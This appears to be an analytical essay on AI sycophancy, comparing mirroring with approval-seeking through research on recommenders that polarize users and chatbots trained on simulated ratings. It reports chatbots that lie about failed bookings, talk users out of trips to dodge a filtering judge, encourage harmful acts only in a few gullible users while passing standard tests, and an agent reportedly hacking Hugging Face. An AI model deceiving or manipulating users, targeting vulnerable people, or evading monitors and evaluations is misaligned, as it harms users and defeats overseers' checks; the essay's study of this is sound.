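Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) pointed out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that a system judged on how well it predicts clicks can improve by predicting better or by making its users easier to predict. It can do the second by driving away the people it predicts badly, without changing anyone's mind. In their simulated news site, recommendations affected both what users liked and how often they came back. After a few hundred steps, a single type of user typically remained. An assistant could likewise raise its average rating by annoying Ben until he left, without changing his opinion of the road.

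In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) simulated users whose tastes could change. Users with particular tastes chose less randomly, so a recommender could get more engagement from them. A recommender trained by reinforcement learning to maximize engagement over the long run shifted the whole group's tastes to the same point. It scored 7.49 on engagement, compared with 5.71 for a short-sighted recommender that changed users' tastes less.

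Carroll and colleagues then scored the users' choices again by the tastes those users had started with. The short-sighted recommender scored 1.99 and the long-term one −0.08. The long-term recommender had kept people engaged with things worth nothing to them by their original standards. However, all the users started with similar tastes, so the simulation couldn't show opposed users moving in different directions. The researchers also chose a setting that would reward changing users.

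The closest match to Ana and Ben is in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021). The paper's recommender showed each user 30 political posts, one at a time, from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. A strongly left-wing user initially clicked on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others, and a strongly right-wing user did the reverse. Kasirzadeh and Evans also had posts from the other side make users more partisan, an effect that some research has found on social media.

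The recommender learned a strategy with several stages. With left-wing users, it spent roughly the first quarter of the session inferring their politics. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on but which moved them further left. It then switched to left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. With right-wing users it reversed the order of the posts, and with centrists, whom it couldn't polarize, it showed what they liked.

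A recommender that only fitted its choices to its users would never have shown right-wing posts to a user it knew was strongly left-wing, because each one lowered expected immediate clicks by about 0.3. Showing those posts makes sense only as a way to get more clicks later.

It isn't clear how much polarizing users increased rewards. A simple recommender earned similar rewards by choosing its first ten posts at random, then staying with whichever source had done best. But about a third of those random posts would have come from the opposing side and polarized the user too, so the comparison may understate the gain from polarization.

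Kasirzadeh and Evans also propose a definition that separates fitting users' preferences from changing them. A recommender exploits its influence on users if the same training would have produced a different policy had recommendations not affected later preferences. Ordinary mirroring doesn't meet this definition, because training on ratings would teach an assistant to agree with Ana even if nothing could change her mind.

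### Evidence from real platforms

The clearest recent effect of a real recommender was to move users in one direction, whereas Russell's mechanism should push them apart. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports a 2023 experiment that randomly assigned American users of the social network X to its algorithmic feed or a chronological one for about seven weeks. 4,965 people completed the study. For people who had been using the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on increased engagement by 0.14 standard deviations and moved their views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. It had no significant effect on their party identification or on affective polarization, the gap between people's feelings toward the two parties.

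The algorithm promoted conservative posts and led people to follow conservative activists. Users kept following those accounts after the algorithm was switched off, which helps explain why switching it off had no comparable effect on their views. This may also explain why a large experiment on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 election, which only replaced the algorithmic feed with a chronological one, found no political effects.

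Studies of YouTube have found little sign that its recommendations drive people to extremes. *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects* (Liu, Hu et al., 2025) reports four experiments, with nearly 9,000 participants, that changed the recommendations to create the one-sided feeds critics fear. The effects were limited, but people watched for only 23 minutes on average, according to the University of Pennsylvania. An earlier version, *Algorithmic recommendations have limited effects on polarization* (Liu, Baum et al., 2023), also notes that academic experiments can't detect very small effects. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi et al., 2024) concludes that what people watch mostly reflects their own preferences, and that recommendations have, if anything, made it more moderate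 since YouTube changed its algorithm in 2019.

These results count against the idea that recommenders reliably make people more extreme. They are weaker evidence about whether recommenders make people more predictable, because the experiments measured political views and someone can become more predictable in other ways. For example, a person who comes to watch only cookery videos is easy to predict, whatever her politics. So the simulations give good reason to think the incentive exists, but the field evidence doesn't show that platforms have acted on it in the way Russell described.

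### Training a chatbot on simulated thumbs-up ratings

The argument can be extended to language models, which write their own replies instead of choosing from a list of posts. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) tests what a chatbot learns when it is trained directly on users' reactions. The experiments started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model already trained to behave safely. Other language models played the users and rated its replies from 1 to 10.

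To train the chatbot, the researchers collected a batch of its conversations and treated the best-rated sixteenth as having received a thumbs-up and the worst-rated sixteenth a thumbs-down. They adjusted the model to make replies like those in the first group more likely and replies like those in the second less likely, then repeated the process with the adjusted model until the ratings stopped rising. The table describes the four settings they used.

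| Setting | What pleased the simulated users | What the chatbot learned |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about politics | Agreement with their politics | To agree with even the most extreme views |
| Therapy-style chats with people tempted by drugs, theft or violence | Encouragement to give in | To encourage them, sometimes with practical tips |
| Bookings that fail because of an error the user can't see | Not hearing about the error | To claim success, carry on as if nothing had happened, or talk the user out of booking |
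| Advice on whether to try something risky, such as gambling | Having tried it, which raised their later ratings | To leave out the risks and encourage them to try it |

The harmful behaviours appeared within a few rounds of training, although the original model showed almost none of them outside the advice setting. (It was already fairly sycophantic about politics.)

The political replies mirror the user's views. The simulated users included liberals, conservatives, socialists and members of the alt-right, and training on a single signal led the model to agree with all of them. The therapy-style replies also fit the user, even when the advice is dangerous, because these users had already expressed a strong desire to do the harmful thing.

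Agreeing with users doesn't explain how the chatbot handled failed bookings. When it couldn't book one user's flight to New York, it asked whether they were sure about going in that weather. If the user decides to stay home, the failed booking no longer matters and the chatbot has no bad news to break. Raising these doubts changed what users wanted, while the chatbot's false claims that bookings had succeeded changed only their beliefs.

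In the advice setting, users were undecided and had no firm view to mirror. The chatbot nudged them toward the risky choice because people who made that choice gave higher ratings afterwards. It pushed everyone the same way, so a population of such users would, on net, drift toward gambling or smoking, even though the reward depended only on their ratings.

### Singling out two users in a hundred

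Most people in distress would probably not reward a chatbot for encouraging them to steal, so Williams and colleagues repeated the therapy-style training with a mixed population. Some users were "gameable", meaning that harmful replies could lead them to give good feedback, and the rest rewarded sensible advice. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them and behaved properly with nearly everyone else.

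This is less surprising once we compare a chatbot that can tell users apart with one that can't. Let $g$ be the share of gameable users, $G$ the extra reward that a harmful reply earns from each of them, and $L$ the reward it loses with each of the others. If the chatbot has to treat everyone alike, harmful replies pay only when

$$gG > (1-g)L.$$

At $g = 0.02$, the gain $G$ would have to be more than 49 times the loss $L$. A chatbot that can recognize gameable users avoids the loss, so harmful replies to them increase approval however small the group is, provided training includes enough of its members for the chatbot to learn from.

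In the main experiment, the chatbot could see notes on each user, which described gameable users as gullible or too dependent on it. In another version, half of the users were gameable, and the only difference in the notes was that gameable users liked red and the others liked blue. The chatbot still learned to encourage the users who liked red, and learned it faster than with the notes on gullibility. Williams and colleagues suggest that the word "gullible" may have made the original model more careful.

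When neither the opening message nor the notes distinguished the two groups, the chatbot could still learn something from how people responded. It had harmful conversations with 75% of gameable users and 20% of the others.

Standard tests often missed the change. Williams and colleagues gave the trained models two of Sharma and colleagues' sycophancy tests and a test for toxic language. The scores often barely changed, even when every user in training had been gameable. When only 2% had been gameable, the trained model's scores were no different from the original's.

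Comparing matched prompts can reveal this kind of selective behaviour, but only if the prompts differ in the detail that the model responds to. If a model misled users based on their favourite colour, a researcher who varied only the user's politics would not detect this.

### Closing off the lie

If an assistant is aiming at a result, we would expect it to find another way when someone blocks the easy one. Williams and colleagues ran something like this test while looking for a way to prevent harmful behavior. They had another model, GPT-4o-mini, read the training conversations and remove those in which the chatbot behaved harmfully. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from learning to claim falsely that bookings had succeeded. It learned instead to talk people out of booking, which GPT-4o-mini was less likely to notice.

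I think this is the best evidence in the study for approval as a common target, because lying about a booking and discouraging a trip have little in common except their effect on the user's rating. But approval is the target of the chatbot and its training together. The judge removed the lies during training, and further rounds of training then led the chatbot to discourage trips instead. The result doesn't show that a finished chatbot would find a way round a new obstacle without more training.

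Another remedy was to mix ordinary safety examples into the training data. In the therapy-style chats, this did little to reduce the harmful replies, even when safety examples made up 75% of the data. It did improve the model's scores on the standard tests, so a developer who relied on those tests could have thought the problem was getting better.

### Would real users teach the same lessons?

Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of their rules were unrealistic, including that the booking tool always failed and that users who took harmful actions gave higher ratings afterwards. These rules belong to the two settings that show steering, so the evidence for steering is less realistic than the evidence for mirroring.

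The constant booking errors seem the smaller problem. Real software fails less often, but users of AI agents often can't see what went wrong, and few people enjoy being told that a task has failed. With a lower error rate, the chatbot would have fewer chances to learn to talk users out of their plans, but it would still have a reason to learn it. Another oddity is that the simulated error message included an instruction not to suggest the booking after an error, which may have made it easier for the chatbot to discover this tactic.

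The rule in the advice setting matters more, because it determined which way the chatbot pushed. If people who gambled had regretted it and lowered their ratings, we would expect the same training to produce warnings about gambling. So the experiment shows that training teaches the chatbot whatever earns higher ratings later, but not that real people's ratings would reward harmful advice. Williams and colleagues reply that they wanted to show what could emerge in plausible settings, not how common it is, and that a few unusual users may be enough for it to emerge.

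The simulated users are a further weakness. In three of the four settings, the ratings came from the same kind of model as the one being trained. A real person who seems gullible in a short profile may still get angry when the tickets don't arrive. The conversations lasted only one or two turns, so training never included that reaction. When the researchers tried up to ten steps, training became unstable and the harm did not clearly increase.

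Model size may matter less than it seems, since harmful behaviour also increased in Google's Gemma 2 models with up to 27 billion parameters, more than three times as many as the Llama model. But all of these models are small by today's standards. A more capable model might be better at recognizing gameable users, but also at recognizing that it shouldn't exploit them.

Some evidence involves people. Williams and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Wen and colleagues, in which models trained on human feedback learned to mislead evaluators about whether the models' answers to factual and coding questions were correct. This is a milder example of changing people's beliefs to win approval, and it involved evaluators rather than users asking for help.

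The nearest real-world case is OpenAI's 2025 update to GPT-4o, which added users' thumbs-up ratings to training. But flattery and validation are mostly ways of adapting to users rather than changing them. The changes Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues found in people's closest relationships could matter a great deal, but they could be side effects of flattery. To show that training had selected for these changes, researchers would need to find that the changes raised later ratings and that the assistant had learned to produce them for that reason.

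### Learning to change people without a plan

Krueger and colleagues showed that an assistant can invest in its users without planning ahead. They built a game in which an agent repeatedly chooses to cooperate or defect. Cooperating lowers the agent's score in the current round by half a point and raises its score in the next round by one point. They trained agents to maximize only the current round's score, and agents with ordinary training learned to defect, as intended.

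Then they trained a population of these agents and regularly replaced the worst fifth with copies of the best. Many of the agents learned to cooperate. An agent that tended to cooperate had usually done so in the previous round, so it benefited from its own earlier choices. It scored well and got copied, even though its training never rewarded it for looking ahead. With one common learning method, agents sometimes kept cooperating even without the copying.

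Moving each agent to a different copy of the game after every round largely solved the problem, because an agent's investment then benefited a different agent. This didn't work well on the simulated news site.

A company that keeps releasing whichever version of its assistant gets the best ratings could also change its users. Suppose one version leaves users a little more certain of their views, and people who feel more certain give higher ratings. The company will keep that version, although neither the company nor the assistant planned to make anyone more certain.

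The chatbots in Williams and colleagues' experiments didn't need to plan either. In the advice setting, the researchers scored each conversation by its average rating. If an early reply happened to play down the risks and the user went on to gamble, the higher ratings that followed also counted in favour of that reply, and training made similar replies more likely. The chatbot could learn to nudge people toward gambling without predicting how they would feel afterwards.

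In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe manipulation in terms of incentives, intent, covertness and harm, and note that people disagree about which of these a definition should require. A system has an incentive for a behaviour if that behaviour earns more reward in training. It has intent, in their sense, if the behaviour results from reasoning or planning about its effect on an objective. Influence is covert to the extent that people don't realize how the system is trying to change them.

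The booking chatbot clearly had an incentive, and its influence was covert because users couldn't see the error that prompted the remark about the weather. It also harmed users in an ordinary sense, since they lost the chance to book some other way.

Harm is harder to judge when an assistant changes someone's opinions. Comparing people with how they were at the start, an option Carroll and colleagues discuss, would count everything they learned as harm. A tutoring program is meant to change what students believe, and Ana should change her mind if the assistant shows her a good flood study. People could instead be compared with how they would have changed without the system. In their work on recommenders, Carroll and colleagues estimated this by giving simulated users random recommendations. For a chatbot, the natural equivalent is the impartial assistant, which has no incentive to make people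 easier to please.

Intent is the least certain of the four. Williams and colleagues looked for it by asking a model from the therapy-style training to reason in writing before it replied. The model nearly always justified its harmful advice as being for the user's own good. It was often willing to deceive or manipulate people for their supposed benefit, and in rare cases it stated plainly harmful motives. Sometimes it misread the user's situation in ways that made its advice look better.

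If this reasoning caused the replies, the model had something like intent. But training had never involved written reasoning, and the model defended its harmful replies when someone asked about them afterwards. Williams and colleagues compare this with people who find reasons for what they already want to do, and warn that a model's written reasoning may not reflect how it reached its answer. I lean toward thinking that these small models acted from habit, because the training explains the behaviour without foresight and the justifications look like additions to it.

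MEG gives the same score to a habit and a plan that produce the same replies, so it can't show which one a model is following. A better test would change the consequences of the model's replies without retraining it. Suppose a chatbot has notes showing that a user always gives one star to anyone who talks her out of a trip, but doesn't mind hearing about errors. A chatbot that predicts its ratings should tell her about the failed booking, while one that acts from habit would still ask whether she had seen the weather forecast.

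## Does the risk depend on there being a common target?

In 2026, OpenAI disclosed that during testing, one of its AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, the case showed how advanced models can bypass safeguards while pursuing the goals that people assign them. People worry about targets because of behaviour like this. A system with a target may find ways around obstacles, and may get better at doing so as it grows more capable. It may also resist correction, because a developer who wants to change its target is an obstacle to reaching the current one.

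Nothing in Ana's and Ben's chats about the bypass resembles a break-in. A mirroring assistant could still be dangerous if it has these properties to some degree, or if serious harm doesn't require them.

### Obstacles, capability and correction

The mirroring assistant has none of these properties with respect to beliefs about the road. When the neighbour changed Ana's mind, the assistant stopped supporting the bypass at once. A more capable version might argue better for whatever Ana thinks, but it would be no better at getting the town to favour the road.

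Approval is a more complicated case. The booking chatbot in Williams and colleagues' experiments learned to get around the filter on its lies by discouraging trips, but only through further training.

A more capable assistant might win Ana's approval by guessing more accurately what she hopes to hear, or by giving her such useful advice about the lorries that she doesn't mind some bad news. Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend in sycophancy among models released since 2024, so greater capability doesn't seem to have increased it so far.

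If a developer tried to correct a purely mirroring assistant by telling it that it was too agreeable, it would say she was right but go on agreeing with Ben as before. It would also agree with a developer who thought it was perfectly safe. An assistant that predicted its ratings would have more reason to mislead developers, since it could behave well in tests and flatter people elsewhere.

Mirroring gives little sign of a larger aim, such as influence over the council, since backing the road with Ana and opposing it with Ben would be an odd way to seek that influence. A system that planned to maximize approval over many years might try to gain more users or control over how people rate it, but an assistant can side with whoever is asking without having any such plan.

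### The case that mirroring is a lesser danger

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, don't discuss sycophancy, but they give an argument that someone could extend to it. A highly capable AI that consistently pursued the wrong goal might seize power as a step toward that goal. An AI whose failures served no goal would cause something more like industrial accidents. To measure which kind of failure is more common, they split a model's error into two parts:

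$$\text{Error} = \text{Bias}^2 + \text{Variance}.$$

Bias is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one, and variance is how much its answers scatter around that average. Hägele and colleagues gave models such as Claude Sonnet 4 and o4-mini the same science questions, programming tasks and safety questions, usually at least 30 times each. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their errors that came from variance. In one family of open models, larger models failed more consistently than smaller ones on easy questions, but not on the hardest ones. The researchers conclude that when advanced AI fails at complex tasks, it will probably fail inconsistently rather than in pursuit of a stable goal.

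A defender of mirroring could add that the assistant accumulates nothing by it. Convincing Ana today brings the assistant no money, computing power or allies, and doesn't make Ben easier to convince tomorrow. Because no plan depends on convincing them, nobody has to fear what the assistant will do once enough people agree with it. Some of the errors also offset one another, as when mirroring wins one extra vote for the road and one against it, leaving the referendum result unchanged. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues built their safety argument around harms that require many coordinated errors.

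However, mirrored errors look like scatter only when we ignore who is asking. Suppose the plan includes a flood study. Ana believes it does, Ben believes it doesn't, and the assistant always agrees with the user. If "yes" counts as 1 and "no" as 0, the right answer is 1. The table shows the error when Ana and Ben ask the same number of questions.

| Questions | Bias² | Variance | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
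| Both people's, pooled | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Ana's only | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Ben's only | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Half of the pooled error looks random, but all of it comes from the same wrong answer, which Ben gets every time he asks. Hägele and colleagues found that averaging several answers to a question reduces variance but doesn't change bias, so Ben could average 30 answers and still be wrong about the flood study.

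Hägele and colleagues also distinguish errors in pursuing the training objective from errors in the objective itself. They worry that as models become more capable, the first kind will shrink and a badly chosen objective will become the main source of error. Rewarding a model for agreeing with people is a badly chosen objective. So to the extent that sycophancy comes from ratings, their argument gives no reason to expect it to become harmless noise.

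### Harm that doesn't cancel

Unlike votes, most harms have no opposite that could cancel them out. If a product has a billion users and its flattery leads one in a million of them to disaster each year, that is a thousand people, whatever happens to average opinion.

The Tom's Hardware article *OpenAI pourrait enfin corriger le plus gros problème de ChatGPT* cites Wall Street Journal reports that linked long conversations with GPT-4o to seven suicides, a murder-suicide, and a mass shooting. The reports don't establish that the conversations caused these deaths, but OpenAI faces at least 13 lawsuits over them. OpenAI has since retired the model.

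When an assistant stops correcting people, it can also do harm in both directions at once. Suppose two engineers are sizing drains for the bypass. One specifies a pipe that is a fifth too small, the other specifies one that is a fifth too large, and the assistant tells both that their calculations look right. The pipes are the correct size on average, but one street floods and the town overpays for the other street's pipe. An impartial assistant would have caught both mistakes.

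Many decisions also depend on how many people pass a threshold. Suppose the beliefs of 10,000 residents follow a bell curve with an average of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.1. A mirroring assistant moves everyone a fifth further from 0.5, so Ana goes from 0.7 to 0.74 and Ben from 0.3 to 0.26. The average stays at 0.5, but the standard deviation rises to 0.12. The table shows how many residents would be willing to take various actions against the road if each action requires a belief below a certain level.

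| Action | Belief must be below | Residents willing before | Residents willing after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signing a petition | 0.4 | 1,587 | 2,023 |
| Joining a march | 0.3 | 228 | 478 |
| Blocking the diggers | 0.2 | 13 | 62 |

The number willing to sign a petition rises by about a quarter, while the number willing to block the diggers more than quadruples. The same happens among the road's supporters. The two petitions might cancel out when the council considers them, but there would still be two angry crowds at the building site.

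The numbers rise because these thresholds lie well away from the average. If an action required only a belief below 0.6, which most residents already have, the number willing would fall from 8,413 to 7,977. The example also assumes that people near the extremes move like everyone else, although they may already have heard the arguments. It also assumes that mirroring increases the spread. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, the ordinary chatbot brought people's choices closer together, which would tend to reduce the number of people at the building site. The more sycophantic chatbot removed most of that benefit and widened the gap in confidence.

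### Measuring influence without a direction

Hardt, Jagadeesan and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Performative Power*, propose a measure of influence that doesn't require a target. They wanted a way to assess the power of digital platforms without first having to define a market, which is often hard in competition law. A firm's performative power is the most that it could change its users by changing its algorithm, averaged over all of them:

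$$P = \sup_{f}\; \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{E}\, d\big(z_i,\, z_i^{f}\big).$$

Here $n$ is the number of users, and $f$ can be any action open to the firm. $z_i$ describes user $i$ as they currently are, and $z_i^f$ describes them as they would be if the firm took action $f$. The function $d$ measures how far apart these two descriptions are, $\mathbb{E}$ averages over chance, and sup picks out the action with the largest effect. An investigator doesn't need to know what the firm wants or whether it is succeeding.

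For Ana and Ben, let $z$ be their belief in the bypass, and let the distance be the size of the change. Mirroring moves Ana up by 0.1 and Ben down by 0.1. The ordinary average of these changes is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(0.1 - 0.1) = 0,$$

but the average distance is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(|0.1| + |-0.1|) = 0.1.$$

The assistant's performative power is therefore at least 0.1, and it would be higher if some other way of answering moved them further.

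Hardt and colleagues prove that, in a model where people adapt to a firm's algorithm, the firm has the most performative power when it can treat each user differently. To see why, suppose we change the example slightly, so that an argument moves people by 0.10 when it supports the side they already favour but by only 0.02 when it opposes that side.

| What the assistant argues | Ana | Ben | Net drift | Average distance |
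|---|---|---|---|---|
| For the road, with both | +0.10 | +0.02 | +0.06 | 0.06 |
| Against the road, with both | −0.02 | −0.10 | −0.06 | 0.06 |
| For each user's own view | +0.10 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| Against each user's own view | −0.02 | +0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |

An assistant that had to argue the same way with everyone would have a performative power of 0.06, compared with 0.10 for one that could tailor its arguments. The second assistant would reach 0.10 by mirroring each user's views. Mirroring produces no net drift in the town's average opinion, so someone who monitored only that average would miss the assistant's strongest influence.

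In Conlon and Schwardmann's study, the extra instruction to be sycophantic moved the two groups in opposite directions, so the net drift was only about 0.01 standard deviations. But the estimated average distance is at least 0.09, and it may be larger because people within each group could have moved in different directions. That is a modest influence, but it came from one added instruction and a chat of about three minutes.

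Performative power measures how much a firm could change people, not whether the change is bad. A good explanation of the flood study would also change Ana and Ben, perhaps more than flattery would. But when performative power is low, a firm has little to gain from steering people. Hardt and colleagues compare a firm that fits its predictions to people as they are with one that also tries to make people more predictable. They prove that the second can do better than the first by at most $4LP$, where $P$ is performative power and $L$ is how sharply the firm's losses can change with its users' data.

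In the same model, competition can reduce a firm's power to zero, because people leave a firm that demands too much of them. Competition may protect users less against mirroring, which requires nothing of them and often pleases them. WTOP News' *AI is giving bad advice to flatter its users* (2026) quotes Cheng and colleagues: "The very feature that causes harm also drives engagement". If Ana left one flattering assistant, she might well choose another that flatters her.

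### Training answers not to vary with the user's view

If mirroring is an accuracy fault, developers can train the assistant to give the same answer whatever the user believes. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (Irpan, Turner and colleagues, 2025) describes a method in which the model answers a neutral question, then learns to behave the same way when the question comes with a user's opinion. Because the model supplies its own training answers, they don't go out of date as the model changes. Irpan and colleagues tried matching the model's words and matching its internal activity, and both reduced sycophancy equally well.

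*On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026) uses a newer version of the method, with a teacher and a student. The teacher gets a multiple-choice question by itself. The student gets the same question with a user's remark in favour of a wrong option, and is trained to respond as if the remark weren't there.

An assistant can be consistent without being right. If it gave Ana and Ben the same one-sided case for the road, it would no longer be mirroring them, but it would move the town's average, as in the top row of the last table. Developers also have to decide which differences between users should affect its advice. The lorries affect Ana's daily life, so good advice to her might differ from good advice to Ben even if the assistant ignores their opinions.

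Consistency training can even make a model more sycophantic. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be self-consistent, acknowledges that this has happened in models that researchers had deliberately made sycophantic. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) describes one way to create such a model, using training examples in which users give correct answers to arithmetic problems and the model confirms them. The model learns to confirm users' answers even when they are wrong. Consistency training can strengthen this behavior, perhaps because treating the user as right is already a consistent policy.

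### Changing what training rewards

If approval is a learned target, teaching the assistant not to echo opinions removes one way of winning approval but still rewards it for finding others. The booking chatbot is an example. A developer who accepted this diagnosis would change the reward itself, for example by dropping thumbs-up ratings or by having people who don't know the user's view judge the answers. Asking users for ratings later is riskier than it sounds, because the chatbot in the experiments by Williams and colleagues learned from later ratings to nudge people toward gambling.

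Changing the reward may not be enough either. Yang and colleagues tested models at successive stages of training for three kinds of sycophancy: giving in to pushback on facts, agreeing with opinions, and protecting the user's self-image. Most of the sycophancy they found was there before the preference stage, so much of it would probably remain if a developer fixed only the ratings.

### What the laboratories do now

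OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how it wants its models to behave, addresses both diagnoses. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI commits to optimizing answers for users' benefit, not for revenue or for time on the site that doesn't benefit them. It also treats truthfulness and objectivity as defaults that only an explicit instruction can change and that "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes". It describes the larger target of benefiting humanity as its own goal, not one it wants its models to pursue autonomously.

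OpenAI revised the document on 29 October 2026, as announced in *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*. The new text includes a case much like Ana's, in which a user who once said "I'm a committed Democrat" asks about a Supreme Court decision. The model should describe what supporters and critics think of the ruling, without quietly slanting the news toward the user's party. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), users can still ask for a particular perspective, but the model shouldn't assume they want one based on what it thinks they would like to hear.

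Another passage criticizes a model that "optimizes for immediate approval". In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz quotes both passages and worries about what models will infer from OpenAI having to warn them against sycophancy at all.

OpenAI acknowledges that its models don't yet fully meet these aims. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 prompts covering the whole Model Spec as it stood at the time. GPT-4o complied on 72% and GPT-5.4 Thinking on 87%. The prompts range from safety to style, so these figures show general progress but are weak evidence about mirroring. OpenAI evaluates sycophancy separately.

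OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed any political bias. Most ChatGPT conversations have nothing to do with politics, so the rate among political ones must be higher. Grading replies one at a time could also miss a slant that appears only when someone compares replies to different users.

Even comparing an assistant's replies to opposite views takes some care. For TechRadar's *'ChatGPT will glaze anyone regardless'*, a journalist told ChatGPT that social media had made people happier, and it agreed only in part. In a fresh chat, the journalist said that social media had made people lonelier, and the reply began "Broadly, yes". The journalist saw a slight shift toward the user's view, but an assistant with a mildly negative opinion of social media could have given both replies without mirroring anyone.

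Some changes deal only with tone. On the day OpenAI revised the Model Spec, it also updated the free version of ChatGPT to use less flattering language, according to Tom's Guide's *Vous trouvez ChatGPT trop lèche-bottes ?* This may make the assistant less tiresome, but Rathje and colleagues' experiments suggest that one-sided facts influence attitudes more than validation does. An assistant that stopped complimenting Ana could still give her one-sided facts by leaving out the meadows.

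Anthropic reports on sycophancy in its alignment assessments, alongside resistance to misuse and risky behaviour that a model starts by itself. It mentions sycophancy together with hallucination, or making things up, in its assessment of Claude Sonnet 5. That grouping fits the view that mirroring is an accuracy fault, although a company can measure sycophancy without deciding what causes it.

### Building systems that don't pursue goals

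Bengio and colleagues would go beyond changing the reward and build non-agentic systems, such as their proposed Scientist AI. They argue that current training methods already produce agents that deceive people or pursue goals nobody gave them, such as preserving themselves. Because the possible harm is so great, they apply the precautionary principle and recommend this change without waiting for proof that agents are dangerous. Scientist AI could help people with research, including research on AI safety, and act as a guardrail on any agents that others build despite the risks.

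This position doesn't depend on showing that today's assistants aim at approval. If Ana and Ben asked Scientist AI how the bypass would affect traffic, it should give both the same probabilities, because their opinions of the road are not evidence about traffic. It also wouldn't get a reward for pleasing them. But people might prefer an assistant that took their side, and a company that kept releasing its most popular version could bring back the selection for approval that the design was meant to remove.

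An AI without goals would also still have influence. *Performative Prediction* (2023) gives the example of traffic forecasts, which can change the traffic they describe. If Scientist AI predicted long queues on the new bypass, drivers might avoid the road and leave it empty. The AI would have performative power over the whole town without aiming at anything. This is why Bengio, Richardson and colleagues want to keep the effects of a predictor's answers out of its training.
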